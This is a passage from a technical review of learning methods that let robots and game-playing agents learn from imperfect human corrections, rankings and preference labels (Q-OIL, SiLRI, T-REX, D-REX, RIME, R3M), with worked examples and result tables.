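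A policy that succeeds only as often as the operators could still be better if it succeeds sooner, which matters in a factory, and it would also get higher values. But the reference policy has its own preferred approach, so its values may be too low for an approach it seldom used. The data therefore show that the policies matched the operators' success rate, but not that they exceeded the operators' skill.

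Different solutions to the same task are a problem for imitation, even when each one works. For example, a policy that averages a grasp from the left with one from the right sends the gripper into the middle of the object.

### A bonus for the operator's steps

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that corrections are more useful as suggestions of what to try than as models to copy. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the task reward at every step under human control. The difficulty is preventing the bonus from also rewarding the mistakes that made the operator step in.

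Suppose the robot can take a sound action and succeed 10 steps later, or it can blunder. If it blunders, the operator takes over for 10 steps, and success comes 20 steps after the blunder. Success earns a reward of 1, each of the operator's steps earns a bonus of 0.1, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%.

| Choice | Value with one shared critic | Value with two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Sound action | 0.35 | 0.35 |
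| Blunder | 0.71 | 0.12 |

With one critic, the blunder's value is 0.12 from the late success plus 0.59 from the ten bonuses that follow. Once the policy has learned to repeat the operator's actions, the critic adds those bonuses to the value of everything that leads to them, including the blunder, so the policy learns to blunder.

Q-OIL avoids this with two critics. The task critic ignores the bonus and learns r + γQ_task(s′, a′), as in HIL-SERL. The optimistic critic, which the policy follows, learns

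r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′).

The bonus now counts only for the step that earned it. The blunder gets no bonus, so its value stays at 0.12. The operator's first action after the blunder is worth 0.14 for the eventual success plus the 0.10 bonus, or 0.24. If the robot later finds a way to succeed from there in five steps, the first of those steps is worth 0.59, and the policy stops following the operator's advice. In this example, the bonus can change which of two actions the policy prefers only if their task values differ by less than 0.1.

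The researchers tested the effect of using two separate critics by replacing them with one. In a simple grid maze, the learner with one critic got stuck. In the simulated robot tasks, performance with two critics was stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while performance with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

They argue that the bonus fades by itself because operators intervene less as the robot improves and their actions become a smaller share of the training examples. Q-OIL also includes a weak pull towards copying the operator, which they found made learning faster and steadier on the longer task. This pull has a fixed weight, so it does not fade in the same way.

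### Comparisons with real operators

Four people then supervised a simulated arm as it learned to lift an object or move a can. Each person used six methods on both tasks, for a total of 48 training runs. Runs lasted 8,000 steps for lifting and 12,000 for the can. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger made some progress but imitated the poor corrections too closely. Neither HIL-SERL's method nor RLIF learned the tasks in that many steps.

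This comparison measures how quickly each method learns from a few corrections, not how good its policy eventually becomes, so it doesn't show that HIL-SERL's method cannot learn such tasks. HIL-SERL normally trains for an hour or more, whereas 12,000 steps last 20 minutes at ten commands a second, the rate in the RLIF robot tests. In the study of the eight operators, the same method reached 70% to 80% success with an average of about 8,300 steps per run, but the arm and the goal started in the same place every time. In the comparison, the robot's starting position varied.

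Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three simulated operators. The one based on progress produced the same ranking of the six methods as the real people had. The one that reacted to single bad actions favoured HG-DAgger, and the one that stepped in at random favoured HIL-SERL's method. The choice of simulated operator can therefore change which method appears best. The progress-based operator's exact match with real people is weakened as evidence because two of the six methods had failed with real people, and the order of two failures means little.

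They also varied the skill of the simulated operator. When the operator's actions always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive with the methods that use a task reward. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest operators, whose own success rates were between 42% and 58%.

One person supervised a real robot arm's training on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. Each test had only 10 or 20 attempts.

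The hardest tasks needed two arms. The researchers started with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They adapted it with 25 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a smaller policy to adjust its movements. For comparison, they trained the same system without the bonus, using the task reward and the pull towards the operator's actions.

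| Task | Test attempts | Success without bonus | Success, Q-OIL | Human control in training, without bonus | Human control in training, Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 10 | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

For the bottle, the difference between 15 successes and none is far too large to be explained by luck in the test attempts. For the coffee beans, the difference was seven successes to three, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The figures also seem to come from a single training run per method, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. The comparison is between learning methods, so it doesn't show whether either policy did better than its operator.

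### Following the operator where the operator is consistent: SiLRI

Q-OIL gives every correction the same bonus, although a person may be skilled at one part of a task and clumsy at another. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. Operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their movements varied widely in the parts that required precision. The paper's method, SiLRI, follows the operator closely where the operator is consistent and relies more on the task reward elsewhere.

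A network trains on the operator's actions and predicts, for each state, the average action β(s) and the spread around it, σ(s). The policy π then minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × |π(s) − β(s)|²] / (1 + λ(s)).

The first term favours actions that lead to success, and the second penalises distance from the operator's average action. The weight λ(s) rises when the squared distance exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1 and falls when it is smaller. An action has six components, each between −1 and 1. The threshold is 0.4 when the spread σ(s) is 0.05, and 1.9 when it is 0.3.

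In two of the tasks, the average weight on imitation rose above 1 early in training, so imitation dominated. In one of them, opening a cabinet, the weight later settled at about 0.3, which made imitation 23% (0.3/1.3) of the total weight.

Like Corrective COACH, SiLRI is vulnerable to operators who make the same mistake consistently. If an operator always approaches the hook from an awkward angle, the spread of their actions is small, so SiLRI keeps the policy close to the mistake. The task reward can still pull the policy away, but SiLRI's resistance is strongest when the spread is small.

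Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm, and it reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. A conference version of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports the same speed-up on nine tasks. After training, Zhao's team tested four of the tasks with 15 attempts each, first under the training conditions and then while someone moved the object. The table gives both success rates.

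| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93%, then 7% | 93%, then 33% | 100%, then 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53%, then 27% | 27%, then 20% | 67%, then 47% |
| Hanging the knot | 53%, then 27% | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87%, then 27% | 47%, then 27% | 87%, then 80% |

HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its own tests. Objects could be up to 30 cm away, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. Zhao and colleagues explain that methods without imitation need more time to explore such a large space, but training stopped after 40 to 65 minutes.

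HG-DAgger learned fastest in the first ten minutes. On the knot task, its success rate then fell to 40% as more poor corrections came in, while SiLRI held 100% after an hour. A version of SiLRI with a constant imitation weight of 0.5 declined similarly on the bin task as it received more feedback. Both declines would be expected if the poor corrections share a pattern instead of averaging out.

The SiLRI policy surpassed its operator in speed at closing the bin and inserting a USB plug, taking fewer steps than the operator had averaged in 20 successful demonstrations. But the robot needed an hour to learn to hang the knot, which Zhao and colleagues note even an unskilled person can do after a few minutes of practice.

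The T-block experiment used a skilled and an unskilled operator to vary the quality of the corrections. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to finish the task by remote control, and the unskilled one needed 125. SiLRI averaged about 74% success across its two training runs. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, and its two runs differed much more. Each operator supervised only one run per method, so part of that difference may be chance.

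### Keeping the reward and the operator reliable

All these methods use the task reward to decide when the operator is wrong, so errors in the reward are more dangerous than errors in the corrections. The reward classifier in HIL-SERL is usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but it runs at every step. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a 90-step attempt would have a 60% chance of at least one false success.

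Zhao and colleagues found that classifiers with up to 95% precision still made many mistakes during training. Their operators could correct the classifier's output with a foot pedal, and the classifier was then retrained. The task reward therefore also depends on a person's ability to see whether the knot is on the hook, but not on their ability to hang it there.

They also gave operators a procedure for when to step in. The operator gives complete demonstrations in the first three to five attempts. The operator then lets the robot explore even when it goes badly off course, and steps in early only if it has gone wrong twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

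The people in the Q-OIL study, by contrast, tended to step in whenever progress stalled. Zhao and colleagues report that too many interventions slow learning, and that timing mattered most for the methods that depend on exploration, including HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL's developers similarly warn that frequent long takeovers ending in success can make the critic overestimate the value of the states leading up to them. Some of the success in these studies may therefore come from good instructions to the operators, which an untrained user would not have.

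### Corrections as comparisons: OHP-RL

SiLRI still copies the operator's actions to some extent. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a takeover as a comparison in which the operator preferred their own action to the robot's. Training moves the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one, while also optimising the task reward.

The strength of this push depends on the state. Where the operator has intervened, its target is

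1 / (1 + e^(−A)),

where A is the critic's value for the operator's action minus its value for the action the policy would choose now. If the two are equal, the strength is 50%. Success earns a reward of 1, so A should mostly lie between −1 and 1 and the strength between 27% and 73%. The operator's influence therefore weakens as the policy improves but does not vanish. In other states, training pushes the strength towards zero.

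Mo and colleagues tested OHP-RL on a real robot arm that had to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. OHP-RL succeeded in 100%, 70% and 68% of attempts respectively, SiLRI in 100%, 46% and 66%, and HIL-SERL in 98%, 36% and 16%. Corrections were of little use on these tasks without a task reward. HACO, an older method that learns from takeovers but ignores the task reward, succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of attempts, and removing the task-reward part of OHP-RL's policy training cut its success rate on the bell from 100% to 34%.

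In another test, the researchers deliberately made the corrections worse by having the operator only move the arm away from danger, instead of steering the sandbag towards its target. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. The error is systematic because every correction now leads to safety rather than to the goal. SiLRI may follow consistent behaviour like this retreat most closely. OHP-RL only needs the operator's action to be better than the one it replaced, which is an easier condition to meet.

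### Automating part of the correction

If people mostly step in when progress stalls, a program that detects stalls could handle some of the interventions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) added such a program to HIL-SERL. The program estimates the value of each action and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. When the shortfall is large enough, it searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar situation and picks a promising state that the robot reached later in the same attempt. A recovery policy trained by imitation on those attempts then steers the robot towards that state.

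The memory keeps only takeovers that led to a state with a high estimated value. This should filter out many poor corrections, such as the 30% in the Q-OIL study that moved the robot away from its goal. But the program can recover only from problems that resemble those in its memory. A poor value estimate will also trigger the program too early or too late.

On five real tasks with 20 test attempts each, HIL-SERL succeeded in 81% of attempts alone and 88% with UniIntervene. That difference could easily be chance. The reduction in human effort is clearer, with people controlling 34.3% of the training steps with HIL-SERL alone and 14.6% with UniIntervene.

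*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot learn during training which kind of help to use. At each decision point, the system can leave control with the policy, guide the arm back to a successful demonstration, or run a short program written for the task. Using help incurs a small penalty. The system also withholds help at regular intervals to check how well the policy performs alone, because otherwise a reliable helper could keep the policy from practising.

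The final policies succeeded in 89.7% of attempts across five tasks, three of which share their names with tasks in the earlier study. HIL-SERL and UniIntervene each succeeded in 83.7%. People controlled only 0.77% of the steps, so mistakes in their live corrections hardly matter during training. The system depends instead on the demonstrations, the task programs and the software that locates objects, any of which can be wrong in the same way every time.

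The amount of human control also depends heavily on how the operator behaves. On the whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL succeeded 85% of the time in both studies, but people controlled 30.5% of the steps in one and 63.1% in the other.

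## Learners that outperform their demonstrations: limited interfaces and ranked attempts

The operators in the previous section could step in while the robot was learning. Often, though, a learner has only recordings of someone performing the task, and imitating them does not train it to do better than the demonstrator. To do better, it needs further information, such as where the task ends, which attempts were better, or what other people did in the same situation.

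### Demonstrations through a limited interface

A person who steers a robot arm with a game controller may have to move it along one axis at a time, which is slower than moving diagonally, as the arm itself can. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, developed a way for the robot to learn the task from such demonstrations without being as slow. They assume that the demonstrator always reaches the goal and does so as well as the interface allows.

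Their method, LfCD-GRIP, ignores the demonstrator's actions and uses only the states they passed through. A state that came k steps before the goal gets a proximity of δ^k, where δ is slightly below 1. If δ is 0.95, the goal has a proximity of 1, a state ten steps earlier 0.60, and a state thirty steps earlier 0.21. A neural network f learns to predict these values, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

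f(s′) − f(s).

This reward depends on where a step leads, so the learner can earn it with movements the demonstrator could not make. Along any route, the rewards add up to the proximity at the end minus the proximity at the start. Two routes to the goal therefore give the same total, and the faster one is better only because later rewards count for less.

An earlier method, proximity-based inverse reinforcement learning, used the same reward but trained the network to give low values to all the states that the learner visited by itself. This stops the network from overrating unfamiliar states, but it also makes leaving the demonstrated route costly, even for a shortcut. LfCD-GRIP changes this as follows:

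1. The network first trains on the demonstrations alone.
2. The policy then explores. For each state it visits, the network predicts the proximity several times with random parts of itself switched off. If the predictions vary less than they do for the most uncertain demonstrated state, the method treats the state as reliable.
3. When an attempt passes through two reliable states, the method fills in the values between them by interpolation. All other new states get a target of zero.
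4. The network trains on these targets, the policy trains on the resulting rewards, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the learner leaves the demonstrated route thirty steps before the goal and, eight steps later, rejoins it ten steps before the goal. The method spreads the twenty-step difference evenly over those eight steps, so each counts as 2.5 demonstrated steps. The state halfway along the shortcut gets a value of 0.36, the same as a demonstrated state twenty steps from the goal.

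Early in training, the method replaces most interpolated values with zero, then phases them in. Without this precaution, poor early estimates spread to other states and the policy never learned to pick up an object.

### How much faster the robot became

In the simplest test, a learner had to cross a grid from one corner to the other. The single demonstration used only horizontal and vertical moves and took 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally, and its shortest possible route took 24 steps. LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps. All the other methods averaged more than 32, including behavioural cloning, the earlier proximity method, and GAIL, which rewards a learner for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell apart from the demonstrations.

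LfCD-GRIP had a smaller advantage in a larger maze. The demonstrator could accelerate only a tenth as hard as the learner and needed 264 steps on average. LfCD-GRIP needed about 103, and the earlier proximity method needed 113. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding progress instead of copying actions, and interpolation added little. Interpolation probably matters more when the better route leads through places the demonstrations never visited, as in the grid.

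Li and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had to pick up or push an object. LfCD-GRIP finished fastest when only the demonstrator's movements were restricted, and was competitive with the other methods when the learner had the same restrictions. In the pushing task, tightening the limits on the demonstrator made behavioural cloning and the earlier proximity method much slower but had little effect on LfCD-GRIP.

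Planning programs or scripts supplied the demonstrations for every task except the last, in which a WidowX robot arm had to grasp and lift a cube. For that task, people steered a simulated arm with a game controller, one axis at a time, and the policies trained in simulation before running on the real arm. The behavioural cloning policy took 100 seconds and the LfCD-GRIP policy took 12 (11 in the 2026 conference version). Nobody timed a person steering the real arm, so the comparison is only with an imitator. The task was also an easy version, with the gripper always pointing down and the cube in one of three positions.

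The policies surpassed what their demonstrators could do through the interface, though a person with a better interface might have matched them. The method relies on demonstrations that are known to end at the goal, and the policies also needed practice with the full range of movements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not suit tasks without a clear end state. It also cannot distinguish slowness that the interface imposed from slowness that the demonstrator chose. For example, someone carrying a full cup of coffee walks slowly to avoid spilling it, but a robot trained this way would learn to hurry unless the reward also penalized spills.

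### Ranking poor attempts: T-REX

Many demonstrators are simply bad at the task. If they can still tell which of their attempts were better, the ranking shows the direction of improvement. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used this information in T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. A neural network assigns a reward r(s) to every state, and the total R of an attempt is the sum over its states. When attempt j ranks above attempt i, the loss for that pair is

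log(1 + e^(R_i − R_j)),

the negative logarithm of the probability that the Boltzmann-rational model, with β = 1, gives to that ranking. Training minimises the sum of these losses over all pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest learned reward.

Suppose three attempts by a walking robot cover 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the teacher ranks them in that order. Let the learned reward be w points per metre.

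| w | Predicted probability that 2 m beats 1 m | That 4 m beats 2 m | That 4 m beats 1 m | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 5% | 6.49 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.08 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% | 0.49 |

Training therefore makes w positive. A policy that walks 10 metres gets a higher reward than any of the demonstrations, although the teacher never saw a walk that long.

However, the ranking doesn't determine what happens beyond 4 metres. A reward that increased with distance up to 4 metres and then fell would fit the three attempts equally well. So would a reward for staying upright, if the attempts that went farther also lasted longer. T-REX works only if the network extrapolates the right trend.

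Brown and colleagues usually trained on short stretches of the attempts, which gave thousands of comparisons from a dozen recordings. Some of these comparisons were labelled wrongly, because a good attempt can contain a bad stretch. They recorded partly trained programs and ranked the recordings by their true scores, which they hid from the reward network. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the best demonstration in the weakest set travelled 3.7 units. The T-REX policy travelled 15.1, close to the 15.9 of a policy trained on the true reward. However, with a better set of demonstrations for a four-legged robot, T-REX reached 7.3 units, while the best demonstration reached 54.6.

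T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. The table also includes results for D-REX, a later method that started from different demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
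| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These scores come from the best of three training runs for each game, so a typical run would do worse. The very high Q*bert scores are also weak evidence that the method inferred the demonstrator's intentions. The T-REX policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that appeared in no demonstration, and its learned reward tracked the true score poorly. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

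T-REX, trained on recordings of human beginners ranked by their actual scores, beat the best recording in three of five games. In Video Pinball, it scored 20,000 points, while the best beginner scored 4,210. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, require finding a way through a maze while pursuing several aims.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) isolated the effect of the ranking by comparing two methods on small grid worlds. Both received the same poor demonstrations, but only one used their ranking. That method scored an average of 1.8 points below the best policy with 2 demonstrations and 0.006 points below it with 20. The other method scored about 3 points below it however many demonstrations it had.

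### When the ranking is wrong

To find out how much error T-REX tolerates, Brown and colleagues repeatedly swapped neighbours in the ranking of the hopper's attempts. The policy performed well until about 15% of all pairs were in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours is a mild error, because it mostly affects attempts of similar quality.

Brown and colleagues then replaced the true Atari rankings with the judgements of online workers, who watched pairs of videos and picked the better performance. They collected six judgements for each pair and used the most common answer, leaving out ties and pairs where most workers were unsure. Between 59% and 88% of the resulting labels were correct, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

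The share of correct labels did not predict success. In Beam Rider, only 63% were correct, yet the policy scored 3,457, slightly more than with the true ranking. In Pong, 80% were correct, but the policy scored −13, worse than the best demonstration. Enduro had the least accurate labels, at 59%, and its policy scored almost nothing. Results varied possibly because the errors fell on close pairs in some games and on informative ones in others, but the study did not examine this.

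Attempts can also be ranked without human judgement. Brown and colleagues ranked the simulated robots' attempts by when the learning program produced them, relying on the program having improved with practice. The results were similar in most cases.

### Making worse attempts on purpose: D-REX

If nobody has ranked the demonstrations, a program can generate attempts whose ranking is predictable. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained an imitator by behavioural cloning and then made it choose random actions at different rates (2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time in the Atari games). Their method, D-REX, ranks attempts with fewer random actions above those with more and passes the ranking to T-REX. Features that become rarer as random actions increase, such as staying on the road, are probably good.

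The added information is an assumption that random actions lower performance. This holds if the demonstrator was better than chance and the imitator learned something from them. Brown and colleagues checked it in nine tasks and found that performance fell fairly steadily as noise increased.

They also prove a condition under which the learned policy must beat the demonstrator. Let J* be the true total reward of the best possible policy and J_D that of the demonstrations. The policy is certain to do better than the demonstrations if

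J* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε_Φ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from the best policy's, ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the condition holds only if the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than 2 points. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to surpass. The condition is hard to check because ε depends on every state, including those that no attempt has visited.

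D-REX beat the best demonstration in both simulated robot tasks and six of the seven Atari games. In every Atari game except Pong, it also did better than a policy rewarded only for each step it survived, so in most games the learned reward was more than a preference for staying alive. The Q*bert score again came from a loophole in the game.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) builds on this idea with SSRR, a method that estimates how much each amount of noise lowers performance instead of only ranking the attempts. SSRR outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robot tasks. However, *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) cites a further study of SSRR, which found that the gain over the demonstrator came mainly from the rule that more noise means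 worse performance, not from the exact form of the reward.

SSRR failed when Li and colleagues tested it with restricted demonstrators. They argue that methods of this family, including T-REX and D-REX, assume that the best behaviour is already in the data. But the T-REX hopper travelled four times as far as its best demonstration, which doesn't fit that claim. A better explanation may be that adding random actions to a slow demonstration shows what makes it worse, but not which faster movements would make it better.

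The main danger for all these methods is a reward that fits the ranking for the wrong reason. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end and learners can mistake running to the right for the goal. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, mistaken preferences and incomplete views of the state all make such confusion worse. Optimising the wrong reward then moves the policy away from the behaviour the reward was trained on, until it scores high on the learned reward and low on the true one. A policy has to leave that familiar behaviour to surpass the demonstrations, and errors in the reward are hardest to detect there.

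Some methods seek new behaviour without ranking the demonstrations. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined imitation with a reward for exploring states that deviate from the demonstrations. Their policies outperformed the demonstrator on Atari games and simulated robots. This reward should help most where exploring tends to raise the score, as it does in many video games.

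### Chess players who make different mistakes

A learner can also outperform its demonstrators by pure imitation if there are many of them and they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks of the kind used for language models to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. None received the players' ratings, the rules or a picture of the board.

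Such a network gives a probability for every possible move. A setting called temperature, τ, determines how it chooses among them. The usual rule raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. As τ approaches zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose two players often reach the same position. Each finds the good move 45% of the time, and otherwise they make different blunders:

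| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Network, τ = 1 | Network, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 45% | 45% | 45% | 99% |
| Blunder A | 55% | 0% | 27.5% | 1% |
| Blunder B | 0% | 55% | 27.5% | 1% |

At τ = 1, the network is no better than either player. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if every player is equally likely to supply the move in each position, exact imitation earns the average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote in which the votes against the good move are divided between the two blunders.

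At τ = 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, measured in games against the chess program Stockfish. By Stockfish's evaluation, the lower temperature raised the 1000 network's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding blunders at a few important moments.

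The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found less variety in the moves when the data included stronger players, which supports this explanation. But the explanation is tentative, because they could measure variety only in positions that occurred often, mainly in openings and endgames.

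The two successful networks outperformed the best players in their data, but not the stricter standard of always playing the move those players favoured on balance. The extra information that let them outperform the best players came from disagreement among the players. If most players fall for the same trap, sampling at a low temperature makes the network fall for it every time instead of most of the time.

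*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) likewise concludes that low temperature helps only when errors are uncorrelated. It adds two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources. The imitator can combine the knowledge of specialists, provided they mostly stick to their own fields, or it can join facts from different sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Neither way involves discovering a new skill. Zhang and colleagues make the same reservation about their chess networks, which removed human errors but showed no evidence of finding solutions that a human expert could not.

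## Preference comparisons with flipped labels

T-REX learns from rankings of recordings made in advance. More often, the teacher compares short clips of the policy while it is still training. The teacher picks the better clip in each pair, and a reward model, a neural network that scores every step, learns to predict these choices. The policy trains on those scores and produces new clips, and the cycle repeats. A wrong label therefore affects the policy only through the reward model, and the harm depends on how the model fits that label.

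### How hard one label pulls

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann-rational model of a teacher with β = 1. If the model's rewards for clips A and B add up to R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))).

As in T-REX, the loss for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The gradient of this loss with respect to the difference R_A − R_B has a magnitude of one minus that probability, so the labels to which the model gave the lowest probability affect the difference most.

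Suppose A is really better in both of these pairs, and the model already ranks them correctly.

| Pair | R_A − R_B | Probability of A | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.2 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Clear-cut | 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

On the close pair, a flipped label cancels the pull of 1.2 correct ones. On the clear-cut pair, it cancels the pull of 55.

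Which pair is mislabelled can greatly affect the finished reward. Suppose a walking robot's reward is w points per metre, and the teacher compares ten pairs of walks that differ by 4 metres and ten that differ by 0.2 metres. If the only wrong label is on a 0.2-metre pair, the best fit is w = 11, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on the 0.2-metre pairs. If the wrong label is instead on a 4-metre pair, w falls to 0.62 and that probability falls to 53%.

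If the reward model has a single weight, the flipped label only shrinks the reward, and walking farther still gets a higher reward than walking less far. A neural network has many weights, so it can also fit the flipped label by rewarding a feature that happens to distinguish the worse clip, such as a stumble.

### Sorting labels by their loss: RIME

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, used the loss to find wrong labels. They started from PEBBLE, an algorithm in which the policy first explores by itself, earning a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, before the teacher compares any clips. PEBBLE treats every label as correct. RIME adds a filter, which works as follows each time the reward model trains:

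1. It finds ρ, the highest loss among the labels used in the last update.
2. It sets a threshold of −log ρ + ρ/2, plus a tolerance that starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. The tolerance keeps the filter from rejecting correct labels just because the policy has started to behave in new ways.
3. It keeps the labels whose loss is below the threshold.
4. It reverses labels with a loss above 6.9, which means that the model gave them less than one chance in a thousand.
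5. It leaves out the labels in between.

The threshold follows from assuming that no correct label would have a loss above ρ. The model then gives every correct label a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the opposite label. A flipped label therefore has a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is approximately −log ρ + ρ/2. If ρ is 0.1, flipped labels have losses of at least 2.35 and are easy to spot. On the close pair above, a correct label has a loss of 0.60, and setting ρ to that value lowers the minimum for a flipped label to 0.80. The filter is therefore weakest on close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm.

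Unlike CANDERE-COACH, RIME doesn't need a known error rate or any labels known to be correct. But its filter relies on the reward model, and an untrained reward model would reject labels almost arbitrarily and then train on its own mistakes. Before the first comparison, Cheng and colleagues therefore train the reward model to predict the exploration bonus. This warm start also prevents a sudden drop in performance when the policy switches from exploring to following the teacher.

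The simulated teacher preferred the clip with the higher task reward, and a program reversed the teacher's labels at random. The table gives averages over five error rates up to 30%.

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, score | 692 | 838 |
| Running "cheetah", score | 605 | 602 |
| Four-legged walker, score | 209 | 416 |
| Pressing a button, success | 50% | 86% |
| Sweeping a ball into a hole, success | 19% | 52% |
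| Hammering, success | 26% | 42% |

RIME did clearly better on most tasks but no better on the cheetah task. On hammering, the spread across runs was 42 percentage points, so some runs succeeded and others failed almost completely.

The averages also don't show that Cheng and colleagues gave the learners more labels when a larger share of the labels were wrong. They tested RIME separately with a fixed number of labels.

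| Task | RIME, 10% flipped | RIME, 30% flipped, same number of labels | RIME, 30% flipped, more labels | PEBBLE, 30% flipped, more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 909 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Four-legged walker | 484 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 39% | 80% | 22% |
| Hammering | 47% | 2% | 59% | 9% |

"More labels" means twice as many for the first three tasks and four times as many for hammering, where the total rose from 20,000 to 80,000. By the 1/(1 − 2p)² formula, 30% error requires four times as many labels as 10%. Hammering, which got that increase, was the only task to recover fully. The filter makes better use of faulty labels, but training still requires more of them.

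Much of the benefit came from discarding labels with a high loss, which simpler methods can also do. One drops up to 30% of the labels, starting with those that have the highest loss. With 30% of labels flipped, it nearly matched RIME on the four-legged walker, scoring 295, but scored only 572 on the two-legged walker, compared with 741 for RIME. On the two-legged walker, RIME's filter and warm start each added little alone (457 and 483, compared with 431 for PEBBLE), so the gain came from combining them.

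None of these policies could surpass the teacher's standard, because the labels came from the task reward. A policy trained directly on that reward served as the upper limit, and every method that learned from faulty labels performed worse.

### Limiting the pull of each label: R3M

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every label but limit its effect. Their method, R3M, assumes that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that a few are outliers. It gives each pair i its own correction δ_i and predicts the label with probability

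1 / (1 + e^(−(R_w − R_l + δ_i))),

where R_w is the reward of the clip the teacher preferred and R_l that of the other. A positive δ_i explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. Each correction costs λ × δ_i, so the method uses one only if the label would otherwise have a high loss.

The best correction has a simple formula,

δ_i = log(1/λ − 1) − (R_w − R_l), or zero if this is negative.

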